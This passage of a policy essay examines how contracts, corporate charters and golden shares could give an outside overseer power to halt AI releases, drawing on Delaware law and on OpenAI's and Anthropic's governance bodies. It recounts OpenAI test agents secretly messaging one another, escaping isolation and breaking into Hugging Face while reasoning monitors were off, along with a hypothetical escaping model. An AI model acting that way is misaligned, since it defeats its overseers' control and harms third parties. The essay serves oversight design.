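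This works only because the developer had to give two weeks' notice. If it could announce a release on Sunday evening for Monday morning, the overseer would have to call a hold before reading anything. The panel also had to work over a weekend. Counting only working days would avoid that, but the 72 hours would then run until Wednesday morning and could delay the release even if the panel saw no reason to extend.

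If the developer had found another escape on 14 March, the panel could have renewed the stop based on this new evidence. Without a right to renew, the overseer could only delay a release, and a developer could wait out the fortnight without fixing anything.

### What a fortnight's delay has to achieve

Suppose that each day of delay costs $30 million and that the harm the stop might prevent would cost $20 billion. Fourteen days cost $420 million. The stop pays for itself, on average, if the probability that it prevents the harm is greater than the cost of delay divided by the size of the harm:

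$420 million ÷ $20 billion = 0.021, or 2.1 percent.

The relevant figure is the probability that the stop prevents the harm, which is lower than the probability that the model is dangerous. If the model has a 5 percent chance of causing the harm, and two weeks of testing have a 50 percent chance of finding and fixing the cause, the figure is 2.5 percent, and the stop is only just worthwhile. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, the figure may be much lower, since the harm could happen anyway.

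The probability needed to justify a stop rises with its length. A 72-hour hold on a product already on sale would cost $90 million and be justified at a probability of 0.45 percent, while a 90-day stop would need 13.5 percent. This is a good reason to let one person order a short hold on limited evidence and to ask for more evidence before each extension.

The calculation doesn't account for the fact that the developer bears most of the $420 million, while the $20 billion would fall mainly on other people. If courts would make the developer pay only $2 billion of it, the developer's own break-even probability is 21 percent. Honest managers could therefore oppose a stop that is clearly good for the public, which is one of the better arguments for letting an outsider decide.

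It also treats the cost of delay as simple to measure. Some of the lost revenue may arrive later, and some may go to a competitor, which hurts the developer but not society. But customers lose the use of the model, and defenders may need it to repair their software. The damage can also outlast the stop. Drilling rigs left the Gulf of Mexico during the moratorium, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

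The biggest weakness is the probability, because nobody can reliably tell a 1 percent chance from a 4 percent chance for a new model, and the threshold lies between them. A single figure of $20 billion also fails to represent a risk that includes a small chance of something far worse. The calculation is useful for deciding in advance how long holds should last, but it would make a poor trigger because each side would choose the number that suited it.

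### Clauses that never bite

A developer can sign a contract with all of these clauses and still never face a stop, because the trigger list can be, as Rosenbacke and colleagues warn, "written so that it is never binding". Developers' own safety policies show how this happens. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined twelve of them in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who had the final say. Many thresholds relied on words like "severe" with no measurable condition, and several companies measured risk relative to their competitors. Such wording may be sensible in a policy that a company writes for itself under uncertainty, but in a contract it would leave the overseer with nothing to enforce.

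Homewood and colleagues suggest that a company could delay a release only over the findings it agrees with. That may help persuade a reluctant company to try a first review, but it in effect lets the company veto the overseer. The wordings in the middle column below are invented, and all could look reasonable in a negotiation.

| Clause | Wording that never bites | Wording that can |
|---|---|---|
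| Actions covered | "General release of a flagship model" | Any use outside the test environment, including previews, updates and internal use |
| Trigger | "Severe risk compared with similar products" | A count in a fixed set of tests, plus a narrow judgement-based trigger |
| Evidence | "Conclusive proof of serious harm" | Evidence that the trigger event probably happened |
| Who decides | "The overseer and management jointly" | One named person from the overseer, with a deputy |
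| Emergency hold | "Following ten days' consultation" | Takes effect when the developer receives written notice |
| Extension | "By unanimous decision of the panel" | Two votes out of three, with named substitutes |
| Appeal | "An appeal suspends the stop" | The stop continues, and the judge rules within five days |
| Override | "Where commercially necessary" | A recorded board vote that answers the findings, then a 48-hour wait |
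| Lifting the stop | "Once the developer has taken suitable measures" | A stated test result that the overseer or a neutral expert confirms |
| Publication | "Subject to the developer's confidentiality policy" | Fixed contents and a fixed deadline |

One way to find such faults is to test the draft against a past incident. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A trigger that required a "confirmed escape" would probably not have been met until July, while "unexplained network traffic from a test environment" would have allowed a hold in May. The parties should also rehearse a stop once a year, because an untested shutdown plan may not work.

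### Recording a decision not to act

A well-drafted power achieves nothing if the overseer never uses it. The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, supervised Credit Suisse closely for years before the bank's collapse and emergency takeover in March 2023. According to FINMA (2023), it carried out 108 on-site reviews between 2018 and 2022 and listed 382 points requiring action, 113 of them high or critical risks. Since 2012, it had issued nine reprimands and completed eleven enforcement proceedings against the bank. FINMA concluded that it had exhausted its legal powers.

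Switzerland's Parliamentary Investigation Committee (2024) disagreed. It called the supervision intensive but lacking in impact, and regretted that FINMA had never withdrawn its recognition that the bank met the requirement of proper business conduct. The committee still held the bank's directors and executives responsible for the crisis, and did not find that misconduct by the authorities had caused it. FINMA (2024) replied that, unlike its foreign counterparts, it could not impose fines or intervene early enough.

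Both sides may be right. A regulator with few options between writing another letter and taking a drastic step will tend to keep writing letters. Withdrawing recognition might have forced the bank to change, or it might have frightened depositors into leaving sooner. An AI overseer that could only block a release entirely would face a similar choice, which is another reason for the contract to allow short holds and partial restrictions.

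FINMA also weakened a numerical trigger. In 2017 it allowed Credit Suisse to change how it valued its holdings without immediately building up substantial capital. The committee found that without this concession, the bank would have missed its capital requirement narrowly in 2021 and by a wide margin in 2022. The concession was legal, but lawmakers said it helped the bank keep up the "guise of sufficient capitalization until the end", Swissinfo reported. An overseer could weaken a trigger in the same way by agreeing not to count an unfavorable test. The contract should treat any such waiver as a decision not to act, require its publication and set an expiry date.

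The committee needed 79 hearings and more than 30,000 pages of material to work out what the authorities had done. Whenever a trigger occurs or a member of the overseer's staff proposes a hold, and the overseer decides against one, the person responsible should write down the evidence, the reason and what would change their mind, which could fit on one page. Without this record, a careful decision against a hold looks the same as negligence or a favour to the developer. Somebody outside both organisations should review these records every few months.

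Such a record could lead an overseer to stop releases needlessly, since nobody wants to be recorded as having approved a disaster. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to a surgeon who keeps the death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. They would judge a decision by what the person knew at the time, however it turned out. If the overseer had accepted on 26 February that the six escapes came from a badly built test, the reviewer would ask whether anyone had checked the test before the release.

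## Binding the board and management to an outsider's decision

A stop clause works only if the developer's board had the legal authority to agree to it. In Delaware, the legal home of Anthropic and many other large American companies, that authority is open to dispute. Section 141(a) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* puts a company's business and affairs under the direction of its board, unless the statute or the company's certificate of incorporation (the charter, a founding document filed with the state) provides otherwise. An oversight contract is not part of the charter. A stockholder, or a later board that regrets the contract, could therefore argue that the directors gave away a decision that the law reserves for the board.

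### The Moelis ruling

The leading case concerns an investment bank that Ken Moelis took public in April 2014. The day before trading began, the company signed an agreement requiring the board to get his written consent before taking any of 18 kinds of action, including borrowing more than $20 million, adopting a budget and appointing or removing senior officers. He later sold much of his stock but kept the consent rights, and in March 2023 a pension fund that owned shares sued.

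The case went to J. Travis Laster, a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in company disputes. In *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*, Laster (2024) held that the 18 consent rights taken together violated section 141(a), because the directors could manage the company only as far as Moelis let them. Under his analysis, a court first asks whether the disputed clause belongs to the company's internal governance or to an ordinary commercial contract, to which section 141(a) doesn't apply. If the clause concerns governance, the court then asks whether it substantially removes the directors' duty to use their own best judgement or substantially limits their freedom to decide management policy.

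The first step is necessary because every contract restricts a board a little. A company with an exclusive supplier can't buy elsewhere, and a loan agreement may forbid dividends, yet nobody thinks these contracts invalid. Laster lists seven factors that help to tell the two types apart, none of them decisive. An oversight contract with stop authority gives a mixed result:

- Three factors favour treating it as commercial. The overseer is an outsider, no section of the corporate statute provides for such a contract, and the developer can end it on, say, six months' notice.
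- Three favour treating it as governance. The contract makes the company wait for someone else's decision, control is the purpose of the bargain and not just protection for it, and the overseer will want a court order more than damages.
- The remaining factor is whether there is a clear commercial exchange. An overseer that tests models for a fee provides a service, but nobody would sign this contract just for the testing.

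The features that make an overseer effective also make the contract look like governance. If the drafter weakened them to satisfy a court, the contract would be close to the access agreements that developers already sign.

A power to stop only a few dangerous releases has a better chance at the second step, because it leaves the board in charge of almost everything else. Laster did not decide whether a smaller set of consent rights would have been valid, but he did find that a restriction in a single area can be enough to violate the section. The most awkward precedent for such a power is *Field v. Carlisle* (1949), in which a board agreed to issue shares at a ratio that an appraiser would set later, within an agreed range. The court rejected this because the directors had bound the company before seeing the appraisal. A promise to obey an overseer's future decision would likewise bind the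 company before the directors had seen that decision.

There are good counterarguments to *Field*. The statute specifically assigned directors the task of valuing what a company receives for new shares, but no statute requires them to approve each product. The legislature has also since allowed boards to rely on outside determinations when issuing shares or agreeing to mergers. Another Chancery ruling, *Sample*, offers even more support. A company had promised not to issue new stock for five years without a buyer's consent, and the court reasoned that a board making a long commitment is exercising its authority, not abandoning it. Laster considered *Sample* an isolated ruling with a dubious basis. A narrow stop would probably survive a court challenge, but that uncertainty is a weakness in a power that the overseer may need to use at short notice.

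### The legislature and the Supreme Court reply

The Delaware General Assembly responded within five months with *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2024), which added section 122(18). The governor signed it on 17 July. Richards, Layton & Finger (2024), a Delaware law firm, explain that the legislature placed the section among the specific powers of a corporation. Despite section 141(a), a company may now promise its stockholders by contract that it won't take certain actions, or won't take them without someone's consent. The contract still can't contradict the certificate of incorporation, or include anything that Delaware law would forbid in a certificate.

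On 20 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Moelis judgment, but only because the pension fund had sued too late. According to Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026), the court did not decide whether the consent rights were valid. It also avoided ruling on the substance of section 122(18), which didn't apply to lawsuits already under way.

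The court held that the challenged clauses, even if unlawful, were "not void, but voidable", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Moelis Founder’s Veto Rights Restored by Delaware Top Court* (2026). A void clause never has effect, and neither delay nor later approval can make it valid. A voidable clause stays in force until a court sets it aside, and the company can defend it by showing that the challenger waited too long. Laster (2026) explains in *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc* that a clause is voidable if the company could have reached the same result by any lawful route. The Moelis terms were voidable because the company could have put them in its certificate.

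This helps an overseer, because a stop clause that could lawfully appear in a certificate should work from the day of signing. The parties should announce the contract and publish the stop clause at once, which makes it harder for a stockholder to object years later, in the middle of a stop. Early publicity doesn't help against a stockholder who sues in the first month.

The law has not changed since. The amendments that took effect on 1 August 2026 revise only sections 242, 275 and 312, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026).

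### An overseer who holds no shares

Section 122(18) of the Delaware Code covers a company's contracts with current or prospective stockholders, or beneficial owners of stock, who sign in that capacity. It does not cover a contract between a developer and an overseer with no stake in the company. But a covered contract can require the consent of other "persons or bodies", and the text does not require them to own shares.

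A stockholder, such as a charitable foundation, could use this by signing a contract that requires the developer to get the overseer's consent. But the foundation would hold the right to enforce the promise, and it might lose interest or sell its shares. Alternatively, the overseer could own a single share. This would need an exception to the rule that an overseer never invests in the developer, but one share that pays no dividend creates no real conflict of interest. A court might still doubt that someone who bought one share in order to sign the contract was signing as a stockholder. The Supreme Court has not addressed this question, so the drafter has only the words of the statute to rely on.

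If the overseer has no share and no stockholder signs, the developer must rely on its general power to make contracts, and section 141(a) applies in full. Careful wording reduces the risk of violating that section. Section 122(5) applies section 141(a) to any contract that lets an agent act on the company's behalf, so the contract should state that the overseer is not the developer's agent and can only withhold consent. The promise should also come from the company. "The developer will not release the model during a stop" is safer than "the board shall not approve a release", because Laster found that Delaware courts consistently reject governance clauses that tell the board what to do. The developer could also cite section 122(11), which lets a company join an arrangement even if this means sharing or delegating control. Unlike section 122(18), it doesn't expressly override section 141(a).

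### Four places to put the power

Section 141(a) allows exceptions in the certificate of incorporation, so a developer can avoid most of this argument by putting the overseer's power to stop a release in its certificate. It could also create a special class of share or give the overseer a seat on the board.

| Where the power sits | Who can amend it | Who can sue | What the holder owes |
|---|---|---|---|
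| Ordinary contract | The developer and the overseer together | Either party to enforce it; a stockholder to challenge it | What the contract requires |
| Certificate of incorporation | The board and a majority of the voting shares, or a larger majority if the certificate demands one | Stockholders; the overseer only with a share or a separate contract | Possibly a director's duties |
| Special class of share | As for the certificate, plus the holder's consent to changes that harm the share's rights | The holder, as a stockholder | Usually nothing, unless the holder controls the company |
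| Seat on the board | Whoever can amend the document that creates the seat | The company or its stockholders, against the director | Loyalty and care to the company and its stockholders |

An ordinary contract can spell out the triggers and tests in full, but it is the easiest of the four to weaken, as well as the easiest to sign.

The certificate is public and harder to change, but a badly worded clause could impose the board's duties on the overseer. Under section 141(a), a certificate that gives board powers to somebody else also gives that person the matching duties. An overseer who took over the board's decision on releases might therefore owe loyalty to the stockholders who lose money from a stop. It would be safer for the certificate to bar the company from releasing a covered model while a stop is in force, because the power to decide on releases would then stay with the board.

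A special share can achieve the same result without a new stockholder vote, if the certificate already lets the board create preferred stock and set its terms. Laster observed that Moelis could have obtained most of what he wanted this way, even through a single "golden share", because its terms would become part of the certificate. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how venture capital investors routinely receive preferred shares with board seats and vetoes over major decisions. An overseer's share would carry one narrow veto and no claim on profits. The share would have to pass automatically to any successor, or a dismissed overseer would keep the veto.

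The main threat to a golden share is a merger. Delaware courts have let a company use a merger to convert preferred stock into something else, removing rights that it could not have removed by amending its certificate. The holder of a golden share therefore needs a separate vote on any merger that would affect the share. Delaware courts have accepted such votes when they were carefully drafted.

A board seat gives the overseer information and a voice, but it is a poor way to grant stop authority. One director is easily outvoted. Section 141(d) lets a company's certificate of incorporation give a director extra votes, and lets a class of shares elect its own director, whom the other stockholders can't remove without cause. Anthropic uses a special class of shares to let a trust elect directors. But any director owes duties to the company and its stockholders, and could hardly publish a damaging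 report over the board's objection. Fan and Nguyen want a law requiring AI start-ups to have a safety committee of the board, which would at least make specific directors responsible for safety, though they would still be insiders in the legal sense.

The best combination is probably a golden share with a briefly worded veto in the certificate, and a contract that sets the triggers, deadlines and appeals. Delaware law allows a certificate to depend on outside facts, including another person's decision, as long as it clearly explains how those facts operate. The parties could then revise a test every few months without a stockholder vote. But the certificate should also fix a minimum, such as the list of covered actions, so that a friendly overseer can't amend the contract until the veto applies to nothing.

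### When directors' duties collide with a stop

Directors of Delaware corporations owe loyalty and care to the company and its stockholders, and courts generally defer to the business decisions of directors who meet those duties, according to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*. A board that studies an oversight contract carefully and has no personal interest in it should be fairly safe in signing. Obeying the overseer's order to stop should be safer still, because section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law protects directors who rely in good faith on an expert's report. That protection applies only if the company, or someone acting for it, selected the expert with reasonable care, so if an outside body chooses the overseer, the board should make its own record of why the overseer is qualified.

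In a public benefit corporation, the directors must weigh the stated public purpose and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, which makes a costly delay easier to justify. But only stockholders with a minimum holding, generally 2 percent, can sue over how the directors balance these interests. A board could also cite this duty to oppose a stop, arguing that the delayed model would help hospitals or defend computer networks and that the company's public purpose therefore requires a release.

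Directors generally cannot break a valid contract on the ground that they now think their fiduciary duties of loyalty and care require it. The Delaware Supreme Court did hold in 1994, in a case about the sale of Paramount, that a contract cannot limit those duties. But Laster reads that ruling as being about section 141(a), and quotes a 2017 Chancery decision that denied directors any "Houdini-like powers to escape from valid contracts". A court would generally cancel an outsider's contract rights because of these duties only if the directors breached them by signing and the outsider knowingly helped.

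The developer's lawyers will probably still ask for a carve-out, often called a fiduciary out. The broadest version provides that nothing in the contract requires the directors to act against their duties. Suppose the overseer has found the 6 escapes in 400 runs and the panel has extended the hold by 14 days, at a cost of $420 million. The directors meet that evening, conclude that their duty to stockholders forbids such a loss, and release the model the next morning. The carve-out lets them override the hold without breaking the contract, and without a written answer to the findings, a waiting period or publication.

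A narrower exception leaves more of the promise intact. Goosehead, an insurance company, adopted one when it settled a suit much like the one against Moelis. Its board may act without the founders' consent only if it reasonably determines that this is necessary to comply with its duties, and it must normally give the founders notice and a hearing first. Laster called this standard tight because the founders could challenge the board's decision in court under an objective test. That protection is useful to founders who object to an acquisition, but it helps an overseer much less if the developer puts a model's weights online before a judge considers the challenge.

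Another possible solution is to let the board use the carve-out only if an independent lawyer confirms that its duties require it. Delaware judges objected to this too, in two cases from the 1990s, because the lawyer's judgement would replace the board's.

A developer can avoid a separate carve-out by letting the directors override the overseer. The directors keep the final decision, as long as they first follow the contract's override procedure, including the 48-hour wait. This also strengthens the contract under section 141(a), since the directors still use their own judgement. The 72-hour emergency hold should have no exception, because it is short and its cost is limited. The board shouldn't have the final decision on irreversible actions such as releasing weights, so the veto over those actions belongs in the certificate of incorporation.

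### Clauses that bind management

Even if the board accepts a stop in good faith, managers may keep the overseer from learning of any reason to order one. The contract binds the company, but the officers haven't signed it themselves. Under section 142, officers get their duties from the bylaws or a board resolution, so on the day the company signs the contract, the board should pass a resolution assigning officers the duties the contract requires of them. The developer should also include those duties in the officers' employment agreements.

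The overseer should not have the power to dismiss an officer who breaks the rules. In *Gorman* (2015), the Court of Chancery struck down a bylaw that let stockholders replace the chief executive, because choosing who runs the company is a central part of a board's job. The overseer can instead report the breach and require the board to answer in writing.

In outline, the clauses could read:

1. Management gives the overseer 14 days' notice of a planned release. It reports any possible trigger event within 24 hours of the first record of it, whether or not anyone has yet worked out the cause.
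2. The developer does not dismiss, demote, sue or reassign anyone for giving the overseer information in good faith, and no confidentiality agreement prevents staff from doing so. It does not cut the overseer's access or budget because of a finding.
3. The developer treats all versions, previews and partner programmes based on the same underlying model as one release. It adds together the computing power of every training run that contributed to the model, including runs by subsidiaries and contractors.
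4. Before each release, a named officer certifies in writing that the overseer has received all the required logs, that the officer has asked the heads of testing and security about possible trigger events and disclosed their answers, that the developer has not divided the release to avoid a trigger, and that no stop is in force.

The ban on retaliation needs a rule about proof, because a company rarely admits why it dismissed someone. If an employee loses their job within a year of speaking to the overseer, the developer should have to show a neutral person that it had another reason. It may well have one, and speaking to the overseer shouldn't permanently protect an engineer who does poor work.

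A developer may split a training run for ordinary engineering reasons, so the clause shouldn't depend on proving intent. Suppose the overseer's power covers training runs above 10²⁶ operations. The developer trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, saves it, and later continues with another 6 × 10²⁵. Each run is below the limit, but the finished model has used 1.2 × 10²⁶, and the overseer has missed a model that the contract was meant to cover. The clause should apply as soon as the planned total crosses the limit, so that the overseer can act before the second run starts.

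The certifying officer needs to be senior enough to hold a release and should not receive a bonus for shipping it. An officer who certifies only "to the best of my knowledge" can sign more easily by not asking questions, so the certificate should list the checks that the officer made. A false certificate alone should be enough to justify an emergency hold. If the officer refuses to sign, the release should wait until the board has heard the reasons. The developer should have to tell the overseer before it replaces the officer, since management could otherwise appoint someone more willing to sign.

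## How OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trust have worked

The two bodies closest to an outside overseer with real power over a developer are both part of the developer's own structure or attached to it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, but it belongs to the board of the nonprofit that controls the company, and most of that board's members also run the company. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a separate legal body that can't halt a release itself. Its main power is to elect some of Anthropic's directors, who could halt one, and a large enough majority of investors can end that power.

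### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

OpenAI's board formed an advisory safety committee in May 2024. It named four directors to lead the committee, including Sam Altman, the chief executive whose decisions it would review, and gave them 90 days to make recommendations (OpenAI, 2024). That September, the committee became an independent body overseeing how the company develops and deploys models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI’s safety committee to oversee security practices as an independent body*. By February 2025, OpenAI said the committee could delay a major release until safety concerns were resolved (OpenAI, 2025). The board had granted this power by its own resolution and could presumably have withdrawn it the same way.

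The committee's power became harder to withdraw in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. Attorneys general supervise charities, so the nonprofit (now the OpenAI Foundation) wanted California and Delaware not to object. Both states attached conditions. California's are in a signed memorandum of understanding (California Department of Justice, 2025). Delaware's are in a statement of no objection, which the Delaware Department of Justice summarised in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

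Under both, the committee stays with the Foundation and can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if the model is within the risk thresholds in OpenAI's own policy. Management therefore can't answer the committee by pointing to a test that the model passed, as it could if the committee's authority depended on numerical triggers.

The company's directors must also decide safety and security questions based only on the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests. This duty is much simpler than the usual balancing in a public benefit corporation. The rule is in the company's certificate of incorporation, while the committee's right to approve the company's safety decisions is in a separate contract with the Foundation.

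The wording of the missions weakens the mission-only rule. Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability, told Fortune (2026) that since neither the Foundation's mission nor the company's explicitly mentions safety, "it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it". Directors still can't ignore danger, because a release that caused a disaster would plainly not benefit humanity. But a director who wanted to release a risky model could argue that humanity would benefit from having it sooner, and the mission's wording gives no way to decide whether that is right. A drafter who copies this rule should name the risks that directors must put first.

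The company must supply, without charge, the staff, technology and other resources that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is needed, the Foundation's board decides. On paper, this is a stronger guarantee of resources than any the embedded assessors are known to have.

### The attorneys general as guardians of the committee's power

The attorneys general continue to oversee the arrangement that lets the committee order OpenAI to hold back a model, but neither can give that order. OpenAI must send California the contract that gives the committee its approval right, along with any important amendment, and must give advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority. Senior people from the company are to meet the California attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee are to meet it twice a year. The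 Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control of the company or a change to its mission, and California can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review such a transaction. Disputes go to a court in San Francisco, and neither party can end the memorandum without the other's written consent.

An oversight contract could likewise require the parties to send every amendment to a public official, which would make it harder to weaken the contract quietly. But the 21-day period in the California memorandum doesn't cover changes to the committee's authority, which require only "advance notice" of no stated length. A good contract would specify the number of days and require the official's consent, at least for changes that reduce the power to stop a release.

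The Foundation could also choose to give up control. It can appoint the company's directors and approve major changes only while it holds a special class of shares, and under the memorandum, its board decides whether to give up those shares. The Foundation would probably have to give California three weeks' notice first.

### Two formal requests for delay

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is its chair's testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit Elon Musk brought over OpenAI's departure from its nonprofit origins. Zico Kolter, the chair and a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, testified in May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models" (quoted in Not For Private Gain, 2026). On many other occasions the committee asked for more information before its final review, which also caused delays. Kolter said nobody had pushed back.

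This is sworn testimony from the person best placed to know, so it is much stronger evidence than a company blog post. But it leaves out almost everything needed to judge the committee, including which models the committee delayed, for how long, over what concerns, and whether OpenAI changed anything before release. Kolter also didn't say when the two requests came, so they may date from before the agreements with the attorneys general. OpenAI also had an interest in showing the court that its nonprofit was in charge.

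The lack of resistance could be a good sign, because a company that expects the committee to insist has little reason to argue. It could equally mean that the committee asked only for delays that management was happy to accept. The informal delays described in the testimony suggest that a body whose approval the company needs can slow a release by asking a question, without any trigger or announcement. That is useful, but it is also the kind of unrecorded power that developers complained about when government officials held it.

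### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face put more strain on the arrangement than any known release. OpenAI's test agents should have been isolated from one another, but some had been exchanging messages since 12 May. By the account in Not For Private Gain, OpenAI then passed several points at which somebody could have stopped the tests:

- On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required".
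- On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the cybersecurity tests on 7 July.
- Over a weekend later that month, agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, took credentials and copied private code. OpenAI's monitors for reading the models' reasoning were not running on these tests.
- Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI realised only after this that its own models were responsible, and said so publicly on 21 July.

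Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about any of this before the attack. Its written authority covers safety practices in "model development and deployment", and its approval right extends to the company's actions on safety and security. That authority seems wide enough to include a decision to restart tests after agents had crashed a server. But outsiders can't be sure, because OpenAI hasn't published the contract that contains the approval right or the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's powers.

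The chair's limited right to information may have been the more serious weakness. Kolter can attend the company's board meetings and receives whatever the company shares with the board, including any additional safety information. If managers don't tell the board about a strange message channel, Kolter won't learn of it through this right either. The staff who decided on 27 June that the tests could continue apparently didn't grasp what they were seeing, and staff in that position would rarely think of writing to the board. Direct access to the logs and a duty to report possible trigger events within 24 hours would help an overseer avoid this problem.

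OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments and more spending on ways to intervene quickly, according to the Los Angeles Times' report on California's November lawsuit over the incident, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI also said that the committee would oversee its investigation. Not For Private Gain thought this oversight appropriate, but if managers did inform the committee in June, the committee is now overseeing an inquiry into its own inaction. The developer's contract should assign such reviews to someone else.

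Six weeks later, on 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had earlier paused some of Astra's training and testing, but it released the model within days of the announcement. The committee presumably approved the release, since it has the final say on such decisions according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI was improvising safeguards that its safety policy was supposed to set out before a critical model existed. The committee may have examined those safeguards closely and had good reasons to accept them, but it hasn't published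 any reasons.

### A second director from outside the company

The 2025 conditions gave OpenAI a year to have a second Foundation director who, like Kolter, doesn't sit on the company's board. On 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who will also join the safety committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He also advises CAISI, the government's testing body, where he will withdraw from all model evaluations and from everything else to do with OpenAI. He is a non-voting observer at the company's board meetings.

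California's text refers to a "current" Foundation director, which, read strictly, could mean someone already on the board in 2025. *OpenAI Report Card*, a hostile review of OpenAI's first year under the agreements, still accepts that the appointment met the requirement. It objects that the remaining nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards.

A company that wanted a compliant director would be unlikely to choose Christiano. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, and that developers should slow down where necessary. He also said that his joining neither endorsed nor criticised OpenAI's safety practices. He can't control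 the committee alone, but he can recognise a weak safety argument without relying on management to explain it, and he could resign publicly if the other members ignored him.

The agreements also require the company to publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Not For Private Gain found none in September 2026, when the first was almost due, and it isn't clear whether OpenAI has published one since. The memorandum doesn't specify what the report must contain about the committee, so OpenAI could meet this requirement without mentioning any delays.

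### The critics' case and OpenAI's answers

Not For Private Gain is a campaign by lawyers, former OpenAI staff and AI policy advocates who opposed the restructuring. But they consider the committee's powers the most valuable thing the nonprofit kept. Their criticism is mostly about whether anyone is able and willing to use those powers.

The committee consists of part-time directors who oversee a company with thousands of employees. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) said that such a committee would need full-time staff and outside experts to be more than a rubber stamp. Ten months later, the group found no public evidence that the Foundation had hired anyone for oversight, although it had hired people to give away money. The Foundation also still had no chief executive. The agreements allow company employees to help the committee, and they may be doing so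 without any announcement. But unless the Foundation employed them separately, they would be checking the work of the managers who decide their pay and promotion.

The group also doubts that the same directors can serve both the Foundation and the company. Nine members of the Foundation's board also sit on the company's board, so when the Foundation considers removing a company director, they are deciding whether to remove themselves or a colleague. OpenAI must give these directors annual training on their separate duties, which may help them notice a conflict but doesn't remove it. The two directors who joined both boards in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are substantial OpenAI customers, according to Not For Private Gain.

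The Foundation's financial stake in the company creates another conflict of interest, which affects Kolter and Christiano too. The Foundation received 26 percent of the company, then worth about $130 billion, and it gets more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the committee in favour of speed. Neither man need gain personally, and the mission-only rule forbids the company's directors from considering stockholders' financial interests in safety decisions. But the Foundation spends its wealth on medical research and other good causes, so a conscientious director might feel that a delay would lose lives as well as money. An overseer with no stake in the developer wouldn't face that pressure.

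OpenAI has answered only part of this. At the *Musk v. Altman* trial, a lawyer asked Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research. He replied that the company is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a grantmaking organisation. The critics took this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders don't see the Foundation as an overseer. That reading is a little unfair, since the question was about research, but his answer was an odd way to describe the body that can halt the company's releases. When Christiano joined, Taylor said the appointment would strengthen the board's oversight, and the OpenAI Foundation described the committee as governing safety practices across all of OpenAI. Neither statement dealt with staffing. Сизов reports that Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents,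 and that OpenAI didn't respond when TechCrunch asked for his view of them.

### Anthropic's trust and the power to choose directors

Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. A special class of shares lets them elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors, and that number rises in stages to a majority of the board. They elected Jay Kreps, a software executive, to the board in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a founder of Netflix, in 2025. Christiano, one of the first trustees, left in 2024 for a government job.

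Anthropic's trustees can elect directors but can't veto a release. In the invented case of a model that escaped its test environment in 6 of 400 runs, suppose the trustees hear about the escapes on the Friday before a Monday release. They can urge the directors they elected to call a board meeting. If the directors decline, the trustees can replace them, but the new directors would have to study the evidence and win a vote, and the model would probably be on sale by then.

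In other respects, the trust's power to choose the board is wider than a veto over releases. A majority of the board can dismiss the chief executive, cut the budget for a training run or change the safety policy, and a veto covers none of these. The trust's power also doesn't depend on a lawyer having foreseen which events should trigger it. If a company's leaders became reckless over two or three years, choosing the board might do more good than blocking one model. OpenAI's Foundation has both powers on paper, because it appoints the company's directors and runs the committee.

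| | OpenAI's committee | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|
| Who serves | Directors of the Foundation | Trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic |
| Power over one release | Can halt it | None directly |
| Power over the board | None itself; the Foundation appoints the company's directors | Elects some directors, rising to a majority |
| Speed | As fast as the committee can meet | Weeks or longer |
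| What investors can do | Remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of them in any 12 months | Change or end the trust's powers with a large enough supermajority |

Anthropic called the trust an experiment and allowed a large enough supermajority of stockholders to change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority rises as the trust gains power over the board, but Anthropic didn't give the percentages in its 2023 announcement.

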